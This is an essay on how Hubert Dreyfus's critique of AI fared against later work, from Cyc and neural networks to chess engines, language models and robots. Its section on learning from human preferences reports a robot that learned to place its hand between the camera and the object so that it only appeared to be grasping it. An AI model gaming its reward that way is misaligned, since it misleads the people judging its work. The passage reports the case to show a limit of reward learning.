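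Lenat's project, Cyc, began in 1984 at a research centre in Austin, Texas. His earlier programs had used heuristics to look for new mathematical ideas and game tactics. They made promising discoveries before progress stalled, and Lenat concluded that a program needs a broad stock of everyday knowledge. His team planned to write down by hand the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader has it, such as the fact that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is also in Washington. Lenat expected to need a knowledge base ten thousand to a hundred thousand times larger than that of a typical expert system.

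Douglas Lenat, who led the Cyc project, argued that earlier efforts had failed because researchers chose their basic categories to suit one task, which worked in the short run but left them "painted into a corner" when they tried to expand. Cyc would use general categories, such as time, causality and institutions. It would need to know enough about bodies and emotions to reason about people, but would not need to have either itself. Lenat expected that it would eventually learn by reading. This was a serious answer to Dreyfus's complaint that researchers had avoided the problem of common sense, and the only way to find out whether it would work was to try it.

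Lenat and Dreyfus agreed about how much a reader has to know. Lenat's example was "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." If the second sentence is "She smashed it" instead, "it" refers to the window. Lenat took this to show how many facts a program needs. Dreyfus thought, as he had about Jack's kite, that readers imagine being in the character's place and draw on their know-how for getting closer to something behind a barrier (p. xix).

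Dreyfus's main objection concerned relevance. With millions of facts organised for no particular purpose, a computer would have to classify the situation, search for facts that might matter in situations of that type, and then deduce which ones matter now. The more facts it had, the longer this would take, whereas people who know more about a subject find the relevant part more easily (p. xxi). Lenat admitted that searches slow down as knowledge grows. He proposed to wait until Cyc was finding remote analogies inefficiently, then study what knowledge lets people skip most of the search and add it to Cyc. Dreyfus answered that this would only add more facts, which might make the problem worse. But the added facts might also help, as a book's index does. Lenat had put off the hardest part, and neither he nor Dreyfus had shown whether his plan would work.

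Dreyfus took the example of gifts (pp. xxii–xxiv) from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu. In a society where people exchange gifts, someone who immediately returns an identical object insults the giver. The return gift must be different and come later, and how different and how much later is a matter of style. Members of the culture just respond to the occasion, and some can even invent a new kind of gift that everyone accepts as exactly right. Dreyfus argued that a database without their skill could not understand a story about gift-giving. But Bourdieu's readers learn about the insult from a sentence in a book, and Cyc could store that sentence too. Dreyfus's stronger point is about the new kind of gift, because nobody could have entered it beforehand.

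Lenat agreed that Cyc would have to extend its knowledge by analogy. He suggested that when two things have some unexplained similarities, a program should look for more. Dreyfus objected that everything resembles everything else in indefinitely many ways, so the program needs a way to pick out the similarities worth pursuing. Borrowing an example from the philosopher John Searle, he argued that no list of the properties of ice explains "Sally is a block of ice", since blocks of ice aren't unemotional in the way Sally is. Lenat held that metaphors ultimately rest on basic notions such as up, pain, cold and inside, but Dreyfus noted that these come from having a body (p. xxvi).

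With five years of Cyc's original schedule left, Dreyfus thought it highly likely that the dream of AI based on symbolic representations would be over by the end of the century (p. xxx). Lenat kept working on Cyc until he died on August 31, 2023. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2023) called the project visionary and thought that many lessons could still be learned from it. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, considered it a "magnificent experiment", though he had never managed to use it. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had long argued for combining symbolic AI with neural networks, was also sympathetic, but he acknowledged in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that many who know about Cyc dismiss it as a failure. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes an essay in which Yuxi Liu states outright that the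 project failed.

Dreyfus was therefore wrong if he meant that work on Cyc would stop by 2000, but right that it would not produce general intelligence. The outcome doesn't prove his explanation, that common sense is a skill nobody can write down. A team could also fail because there are too many facts to enter by hand, even if each one is easy to state. His worry about search seems to have been justified. Within a few years, Lenat's team found that they needed a more expressive logic than the one they had started with to represent even a typical news story, and they needed far faster inference methods than expert systems used.

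### Networks that learn from examples

By 1992 some researchers at MIT, where Dreyfus had once met open hostility, were borrowing ideas from Heidegger. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote two programs, Pengi and Sonja, that played computer games without planning ahead or keeping a model of the world. The programs represented things by their role in the current activity. Chapman's example was "the-cup-I-am-drinking-from", which refers to different cups at different times. Dreyfus admired the work but noted that the programmers still decided in advance which features could be relevant, and that the programs learned no new ones (p. xxxiii). He later argued in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) that this whole line of research had failed.

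Dreyfus had higher hopes for *connectionism*, the research programme built on *neural networks*, which are systems of simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, an article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus in the Winter 1988 issue of Daedalus, describes how connectionism lost out to symbolic AI. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt trained networks called perceptrons to classify patterns. Minsky and Papert proved in a 1969 book that a perceptron with a single layer could not do certain simple tasks, such as telling whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even, without an impractically large number of detectors. The proofs did not apply to networks with more layers, but most researchers gave up on those as well. Interest returned in the 1980s. Dreyfus compared himself and Stuart to Charlie Chaplin in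 *Modern Times*, who comes out of a manhole with a red flag just as the revolutionaries arrive.

Neural networks offered another possible way to produce intelligence. A designer gives a network example inputs with the correct outputs, and the network adjusts its connections until it produces those outputs, without anyone writing a rule. Dreyfus also hoped that networks would refute an old philosophical assumption that acting intelligently in any area requires a theory of that area, made up of stable features and principles connecting them.

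His evidence was NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud. For each string of seven letters, its trainers supplied the correct pronunciation of the middle one. NETtalk began with random connection strengths and produced noise. After many hours of training, native speakers could easily understand it. If NETtalk had discovered a theory of pronunciation, versions that started from different random strengths should have ended up detecting the same features. Researchers examined the units between input and output and found no consistent features (p. xxxv).

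This evidence is limited to one network and one task. In note 46 (p. l), Dreyfus reported that the researchers found a consistent structure in how the patterns of activity were related, whatever the starting strengths. He discounted this structure because it depended on the correct pronunciation as well as on the letters. But a theory of pronunciation would presumably have to connect letters with their pronunciation.

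In the same note, Dreyfus withdrew an argument that he and his brother had made in their 1988 Daedalus article. They had argued that if a network learns one more example that it previously got wrong, its connections change, and so does what some of its units detect. The earlier features therefore could not have been permanent features of the subject. Dreyfus now saw that this begged the question, because a network that had found the correct theory would not have made the mistake and would have needed no change.

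Dreyfus's doubts about neural networks began with generalization. A network that has learned from examples should respond in the same way to new cases of the same type, but he questioned what counts as the same type. When a network gives an unexpected answer, one can either call it a failure to generalize or conclude that the network was using a different type all along (p. xxxvi).

He illustrated this with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a network on photographs of a forest with and without tanks, and it could also classify pictures it had not seen in training. But it failed on a new set of photographs. Someone eventually noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows. None of the introduction's 54 notes gives a source for the story, which has circulated in several versions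 and is probably a legend. A network could make such a mistake, but using photographs of tanks in all kinds of weather would prevent this one.

Designers could also restrict a network to generalizations they thought reasonable. Dreyfus replied that the network would then have only the intelligence they had built in for that context. He also argued that whoever chooses the training examples "is furnishing the intelligence" (p. xxxix). That seems too strong, since children also learn from examples that teachers choose. A bigger problem is that a trained network cannot detect when its training has gone out of date. After the 1973 oil crisis, for instance, even the experts might not have known the right answers to retrain it with. Dreyfus concluded that connectionism was probably just getting "its deserved chance to fail" (p. xxxviii).

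### Learning from reward

*Reinforcement learning* removes the need for a teacher who knows the answers. A device learns by trial and error from a signal that scores the results of its actions. In the brothers' example (p. xl), a device has to find the shortest path from A to B in a city. It draws no map. For each intersection it learns the best direction to take and an estimate of the shortest remaining distance to B, which is called the intersection's *value*. If $d(i,j)$ is the length of the street from intersection $i$ to a neighbouring intersection $j$, the correct values satisfy

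$$V(i) = \min_j\,[\,d(i,j) + V(j)\,], \qquad V(B) = 0.$$

The device starts with poor estimates and improves them as it travels. Suppose its estimate for one intersection is 10 blocks, and it then goes 2 blocks to another intersection with an estimate of 5. The route now looks like 7 blocks, so the device lowers its first estimate and becomes more likely to choose that direction next time.

Gerald Tesauro applied such ideas to backgammon. His program played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, without expert advice about good moves or positions, and reached the level of a good human tournament player. When Tesauro added eight hand-designed features of the board to its input, the program came very close to grandmaster level (note 52). Dreyfus thought this kind of learning fitted human experience well. People learn most skills by trying things, and experts can often judge a situation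 quickly without being able to explain how.

Dreyfus thought that reinforcement learning would need two improvements to match human experts, and that neither was achievable with the knowledge of the time (p. xli). A device would have to respond well to situations it had never met in training. It would also have to approach each situation from a perspective, as people do, and actively look for relevant information.

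The backgammon program already gave some reason to think the first might be achievable, since it handled new positions well enough to surprise its designer. The brothers suggested that backgammon might not require accurate generalization (p. lii), but offered no evidence.

For the second improvement, Dreyfus described a baseball manager who sends in a substitute batter with a lower average than the man he replaces. The substitute has a better average in day games and a worse one against left-handed pitchers, and this is a day game with a left-handed pitcher. More statistics wouldn't help the manager decide which ones count. This is the circle between situation and relevance that Dreyfus had described in 1979. Chapman and Leslie Kaelbling had proposed that a program could learn which features are relevant by keeping statistics on each one and using the features that made a difference. But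 some features matter only in combination, and thirty yes-or-no features form more than a billion combinations.

Dreyfus thought the brain might cope because it has hundreds of thousands of billions of adjustable connections, which he considered beyond the capacity of "current or foreseeable computers" (p. xliv). For this reason, and because so little was known about how the brain works, he thought substantial progress towards brain-inspired AI highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. This is a claim about practical limits, and part of his case now depended on what a machine with a million times the capacity might do, a question Papert had asked in 1968.

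His last objection would remain even with unlimited capacity. A programmer has to supply the rule that scores each action. In a game or a path problem, the rule follows from the task. But Dreyfus argued that no rule states how much satisfaction a person gets from each action in each situation. In his view, people don't need one, because their needs, desires and emotions give them a direct sense of whether they are acting appropriately (p. xlv). This is a good objection to producing a whole human life by reinforcement learning, but it doesn't apply to tasks whose results someone can check.

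### The dilemma and the replies

The introduction ends with a dilemma for all work in AI (pp. xlv–xlvi). Builders of a symbolic system must write down everything that people understand simply by being human. Builders of a learning system avoid this, but they need a device that shares enough human concerns and structure to generalize as people do. Dreyfus thought the second task was at least as unlikely to succeed as the first.

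Dreyfus's target had changed since 1972, when it was digital computers running formal rules. Neural networks also ran on digital computers, but he did not count them as symbol systems, so the broad claim in the book's title no longer followed from his argument. He still held that relevance depends on bodies, needs and culture, and now used this view against learning machines. The weakest part of his argument was the demand that such a machine resemble a human being. On p. xxxviii he wrote only that "perhaps" a network must share the brain's size, architecture and initial connections. By the end he required some such resemblance, though he had not ruled out that a very different network could learn, from enough examples, to generalize as humans do.

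In 1996 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed five reviews of the book and a response from Dreyfus. One review, *Is artificial intelligence a degenerating program*, took up his charge against the field. Dreyfus repeated the charge in 2007.

McCarthy, another of the reviewers, had already answered the Dreyfus brothers in 1986. He agreed that the commonsense-knowledge problem was unsolved, but said this did not prove it unsolvable. Researchers had formulated the problem in the 1950s but did not develop formal *non-monotonic* reasoning, in which a program draws a conclusion and withdraws it if new facts count against it, until the late 1970s. This offered a way to handle rules that hold only when everything else is equal. By 1992 Hubert Dreyfus agreed that there was no proof of impossibility, so he and McCarthy differed mainly about how likely a solution was.

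McCarthy also questioned the brothers' suggestion that children have no theory of how liquids behave and simply learn many typical cases. He could not see how calling a case "typical" differed from the generality that a theory needs, and the brothers had not described the ability to recognise a new case as similar to a typical one. Dreyfus raised much the same problem when he asked the connectionists what counts as the same type, and he had no answer himself.

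The sociologist Harry Collins (1996), in *Embedded or embodied*, accepted Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but found three essential faults in the theory behind them. Collins (2008), in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, held that no machine will pass a well-designed Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, unless someone finds a way to embed it in social life. Unlike Dreyfus, he thought the machine would need only a minimal body.

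The television programme had raised the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth, used a wheelchair and could not use her hands to read braille, yet she acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had feelings, a body that others could move around in the world, and great skill in talking with people (p. xx). This is a fair answer to Lenat, whose database had none of these. But it also means that a person can acquire common sense with very little of the moving, handling and exploring that Dreyfus had emphasised in 1972, which brings his position closer to Collins's.

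## How the predictions about chess, language and learning held up

Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years made chess the most public test of Dreyfus's critique. In the 1965 report, Dreyfus compared the forecast with the programs that existed. A Los Alamos program played legal chess on a six-by-six board. Newell, Shaw and Simon's own program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," Dreyfus wrote on p. 10, two years before Simon's deadline.

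That sentence fairly described the programs of the day, but Dreyfus also made predictions in the report. He classed chess as a complex formal system, which digital computers could handle "to only a small extent" (p. 77), and wrote in his summary that significant developments in that area "must await computers of an entirely different sort" (p. iii). He argued that a human player makes an idea like "danger" as precise as each decision requires, while a program must either use a fixed, crude definition or trace every consequence and end up in a loop.

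### MacHack and "saturation"

While Dreyfus had an article in press, Papert arranged for him to play MacHack, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. Dreyfus lost. The newsletter SIGART printed the game with Dreyfus's phrase about amateur chess as the only comment. In *Future Shock*, Alvin Toffler took the phrase to mean that no computer would ever play even amateur chess. In note 45 of the 1972 edition, Dreyfus printed the whole passage containing the phrase to show that he had been reporting the state of the art.

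Dreyfus was right about the sentence, but Papert had a better criticism. If MacHack was not a significant development because it was no world champion, then Dreyfus was only denying that machines could be superhuman. If it was significant, then his way of judging what computers could do had already failed.

In 1972 Dreyfus played down the chess program MacHack. He wrote that it had won a few tournament games but had lost all of its tournament games in the past two years, and that it seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", just as one would expect given the limitations of digital computers (p. xxxiii). He rated the computer "at best a class C amateur". He added that game playing, like translation, depends on a human way of being in a situation that is "unprogrammable in principle using presently conceivable techniques" (pp. 214–215). His opponents exaggerated too. Donald Michie, a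 leading British AI researcher, had written in 1968 that machines could already play at championship level.

### A better program and a new account

In July 1976 CHESS 4.5, a program from Northwestern University, won all five of its games in the class B section of a California tournament. The following February it won the Minnesota Open against stronger players. Dreyfus called these results unexpected and impressive, and reconsidered chess in the 1979 introduction (pp. 29–32), writing that the game's closed character made a world champion program "in principle possible".

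He also called his earlier account of human play inadequate, because zeroing in did not explain why masters need thousands of games of practice. He now thought that they learn to see a position as similar to earlier ones whose important aspects they already know. One such aspect is whether advanced pieces are overextended or part of a sound attack, which depends on the player's long-range strategy. A program could not find similar positions by counting matching squares, because moving one pawn by one square can change a position completely, and two positions can be similar with no piece on the same square.

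CHESS 4.5 looked at about three million positions for a move, and a master at fewer than a hundred. Yet both saw about six or seven *ply* ahead, where a ply is one move by one player. Dreyfus doubted that computers could look much further without better ways of searching. The arithmetic supports him if a program examines everything. With about 30 legal moves in each position, twelve ply give

$$30^{12} \approx 5.3 \times 10^{17}$$

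positions. Even at 200 million positions a second, the speed of IBM's later machine Deep Blue, one move would take 84 years. But programs can safely skip most of these positions. The *alpha-beta* method drops a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one already available. In the best case this leaves about

$$2 \times 30^{6} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{9}$$

positions, or seven seconds' work. CHESS 4.5 already used this method, so much of the later progress came from faster machines. Ten years after Dreyfus expressed his doubt, The Spectator (1989) reported that a machine called Deep Thought searched exhaustively to about ten moves in most variations.

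In *Mind Over Machine* (1986), the Dreyfus brothers supported the new account with an experiment. Julio Kaplan, an international master, added up numbers read to him about once a second while playing chess at five seconds a move. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The result suggests that strong players don't need to calculate deliberately for every move, but it doesn't show what their brains do instead.

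### Deep Blue

Experts disagreed about the future of chess programs throughout the 1980s. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, in 1978 the international master David Levy won a ten-year bet that no computer would beat him, and in 1984 a panel could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player. In January 1988 a journalist asked the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way", but the computer Deep Thought beat one ten months later.

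Deep Blue defeated Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. The next day, on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer, Dreyfus called this a significant achievement for rapid calculation in a domain cut off from everyday life, but he thought it had no bearing on whether computers would become intelligent in the human world. The philosopher Daniel Dennett accused him of moving the goalposts, and said that Dreyfus had once been sure no machine could ever play chess. Dreyfus denied this and claimed he had said from the beginning that computers could in principle play world champion chess.

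Dennett was wrong about Dreyfus's earlier claim. MIT Technology Review's *Chess is Too Easy* (1998) was also wrong when it said that Dreyfus predicted, in both the 1979 and 1992 editions, that formidable chess computers would remain fiction forever. The 1979 introduction says the opposite, and even his 1965 chart treats chess as calculable in principle. Dreyfus had also held AI to the same standards for everyday language and common sense since 1965.

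But Dreyfus left out the forecasts he did make. He had expected digital computers to make little progress at chess, attributed MacHack's stall to their limitations, and doubted that they would search much deeper. He was wrong on all three points. In 1979 he had also used chess to support his prediction that some experts would stay ahead of the best programs, but no chess player now does.

He also said on the programme that "everybody knew" computers would eventually win. However, the 1984 panel did not know this, and as late as 1996 the AI researcher Drew McDermott told students that computers were many years from challenging the best humans. McDermott (1997) admitted the mistake in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*

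Kasparov had sensed intelligence in the machine's play, and Dennett thought that was a reasonable reaction. However, the Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines* reports that one apparently inspired sacrifice was a glitch. The program couldn't settle on a best move, so it made one at random. This is a good reason not to infer too much from a single move, but it doesn't account for the result of the match.

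### Simon's forecasts by the same standard

Simon was also wrong about chess. He predicted that a computer would be champion within ten years, and it took forty. Dreyfus conceded in 1972 that Simon's forecast about psychology had "been partially fulfilled", since many theories did take the form of programs, though he doubted that this was progress (note 49).

The forecast about an important new theorem is harder to score. No computer had clearly met it by 1967. Dreyfus reported in 1972 that a program called SAM had solved an open problem in lattice theory, but with a mathematician guiding it (pp. 213–214). In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, without such guidance. Machines went far beyond this in 2026. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems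 are. "The Exponential Time Refutation", by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026), noted that the proof came in a form a computer could check. Anthropic (October 2026) posted its own refutation, "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT", for which an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, with a computer-checked proof of the main result (GeekRadar, "OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere", December 2026).

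Simon correctly predicted that digital computers would do these things, but they took decades longer than he expected. Dreyfus was right to reject the ten-year dates, but wrong to take slow progress as evidence that a limit was near.

### Chess without counting out

Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of moves, so its victory did not refute Dreyfus's description of human masters. Neural networks provide a better test. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program described by Silver and colleagues in Science (2018), started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its network estimates which moves are promising and how good each position is, so the search can concentrate on a few lines. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost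 6.

Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, removed the explicit search. They had Stockfish score the legal moves in positions from ten million games and trained a network to predict the scores. The network rates each legal move and plays the one it rates highest. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess.

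The network's play closely resembles that of Dreyfus's expert, who sees what to do without working through alternatives. It also counts against the conclusion he drew from his description of expertise. The network runs on a digital computer, and its only input is the board position, which consists of context-free features. Experience can therefore turn such features into something like a master's judgement, without a programmer defining overextension or any other aspect.

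Dreyfus could have answered that Stockfish "furnished the intelligence" by searching when it scored the training moves. AlphaZero trained without another engine's scores, but it did search. There is also some evidence for Simon's old suggestion that players search unconsciously, so what looks like immediate recognition may include some looking ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. In selected positions, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy.

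### Do networks find a theory?

In 1992 Dreyfus asked whether a network that had learned chess would detect higher-order features such as unbalanced pawn structure (p. xxxiv). If it found the features that masters think about, whatever its initial connection strengths, it would have discovered the theory of chess that symbolic AI had been looking for. If experts did not recognise the features, there might still be a theory, but programmers would have little hope of inventing it.

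In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2022), McGrath and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict human chess concepts, such as king safety, from the network's internal activity, and succeeded for many of them. This shows that the network's activity contains information about those concepts, though not that the network uses it to choose moves. Schut and colleagues (2025), also in PNAS, looked for concepts found in AlphaZero but not in human games. They showed four grandmasters example positions, and all four became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same kind. So AlphaZero seems to have learned both familiar concepts and unfamiliar ones that experts can learn.

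Dreyfus's test also required the same features to appear in networks with different starting points. Li and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, compared image-recognition networks that differed only in their random initial connection strengths, and found that some features appeared in every network and others in only some networks. Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that as networks become larger and more capable, they increasingly represent the same things as similar, even when one is trained on pictures and another on text.

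This kind of agreement differs from a match between individual units and resembles the consistent structure in NETtalk that Dreyfus mentioned in a note but discounted. His evidence that networks find no common theory therefore looks much weaker now. But nobody has extracted a short set of rules that could replace one of these networks, so the older hope of writing the theory down has not revived.

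### Language

In 1972 Dreyfus wrote that machine translation, even of typed scientific texts, was "still over the horizon", and that the horizon seemed to be receding (p. 5). Twenty years later he thought connectionism was getting "its deserved chance to fail". He was more open to it in 1997 on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer, where Dennett challenged him to name something that Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT, could never do. Dreyfus answered that Cog would never understand natural language if its builders programmed it with symbolic rules, but he saw no reason why a computer that simulated the brain's neurons could not be intelligent.

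By 2007 Dreyfus had told Nicholas Fearn, for *The Latest Answers to the Oldest Questions*, "I figure I won and it's over: they've given up." This was a reasonable verdict on the attempt to write common sense down as rules, but it came too early for AI as a whole.

Modern language models use the *transformer*, a kind of neural network that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 and first tested on translation. Training consists largely of predicting the next piece of text. The network represents each word as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it using other words in the passage. The influence of word $j$ on word $i$ is

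$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the network computes from the two words. Training adjusts how it computes them. Nobody specifies which words are relevant to which, and the weights change with each sentence. The network also revises its representations of many words together, over many layers. This is one way out of the circle between words and context, much as Papert had suggested with his simultaneous equations.

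The Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque and colleagues designed in 2012 and named after Terry Winograd, tests the problem Dreyfus had illustrated with Jack's kite. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a reader must work out that "it" is the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Kocijan and colleagues, in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, report that transformer-based systems exceeded 90% accuracy by 2019. They don't regard this as proof of common sense, since a test of isolated sentences can reward shortcuts. But models now also translate, answer follow-up questions and write long programs from loosely worded requests. Dreyfus's chart had put translation and loosely posed problems in the non-formal area, where he thought programs could do nothing.

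Dreyfus had also argued that a network might need the brain's size and structure to generalize as people do. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion adjustable connections. Common estimates give the brain 100 trillion or more, which is more than 500 times as many, and its structure is very different from GPT-3's.

As a defender of Dreyfus could point out, the models probably got their sense of relevance partly from text written by people with bodies, needs and a culture. But this implies that a machine can acquire much of that sense without living a human life, which Dreyfus had thought extremely unlikely. The defender would also find it hard to argue that the models merely perform well without understanding, because Dreyfus told Dennett in 1997 that he was willing to accept performance as the test, provided it extended to the everyday world.

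His worry that networks cannot detect when their learning doesn't apply has held up better. Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently when they lack the information to answer correctly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that this happens partly because training and tests reward guessing more than admitting ignorance. If so, developers can reduce the weakness by changing what they reward.

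### Rewards, open-ended work and robots

Dreyfus's last objection in 1992 was that nobody could write a rule for how satisfying each human action is. Researchers found a partial way round this. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people which of two short clips of behaviour they preferred. They then trained a network to assign each clip a score $r$, so that the probability of someone preferring A to B was

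$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons, without a written rule. Developers later used the same approach to make language models more helpful.

The learned score still only approximates what people want, so a system can raise its score in ways they don't want. In an example OpenAI gave when it described the method in 2017, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the human judges to be grasping it. Dreyfus was right that specifying the reward would remain difficult, though this has not prevented useful learning.

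The difficulty is smallest where a computer can check the result, as with a proof or a program. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) argue that AI does better on such tasks than on open-ended ones, and that the gap is widening. Dreyfus drew a similar line in 1992 between games, whose rules determine the reward, and ordinary human life. He expected machines to fail in ordinary life, but current models do a great deal there, though less reliably than on tasks a computer can check.

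The record in robotics supports Dreyfus more strongly. In 1979 he described Shakey, a robot that moved among walls, ramps and simple blocks. Bertram Raphael, one of its developers, called this setting a sterile "play-pen" (p. 26) and thought a robot that could cope with a normal human environment was at least several decades away. When the company 1X opened orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, it still planned to have human operators guide the robot remotely through chores it could not do alone.

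Dreyfus's predictions were less accurate when he named a particular skill. In 1967, as Papert recounts, he argued that a digitally controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024), D'Ambrosio and colleagues tested a robot arm against 29 people. It beat all the beginners and just over half the intermediate players, and lost to all the advanced ones. However, table tennis has a fixed setting and a clear score, unlike work in a kitchen.
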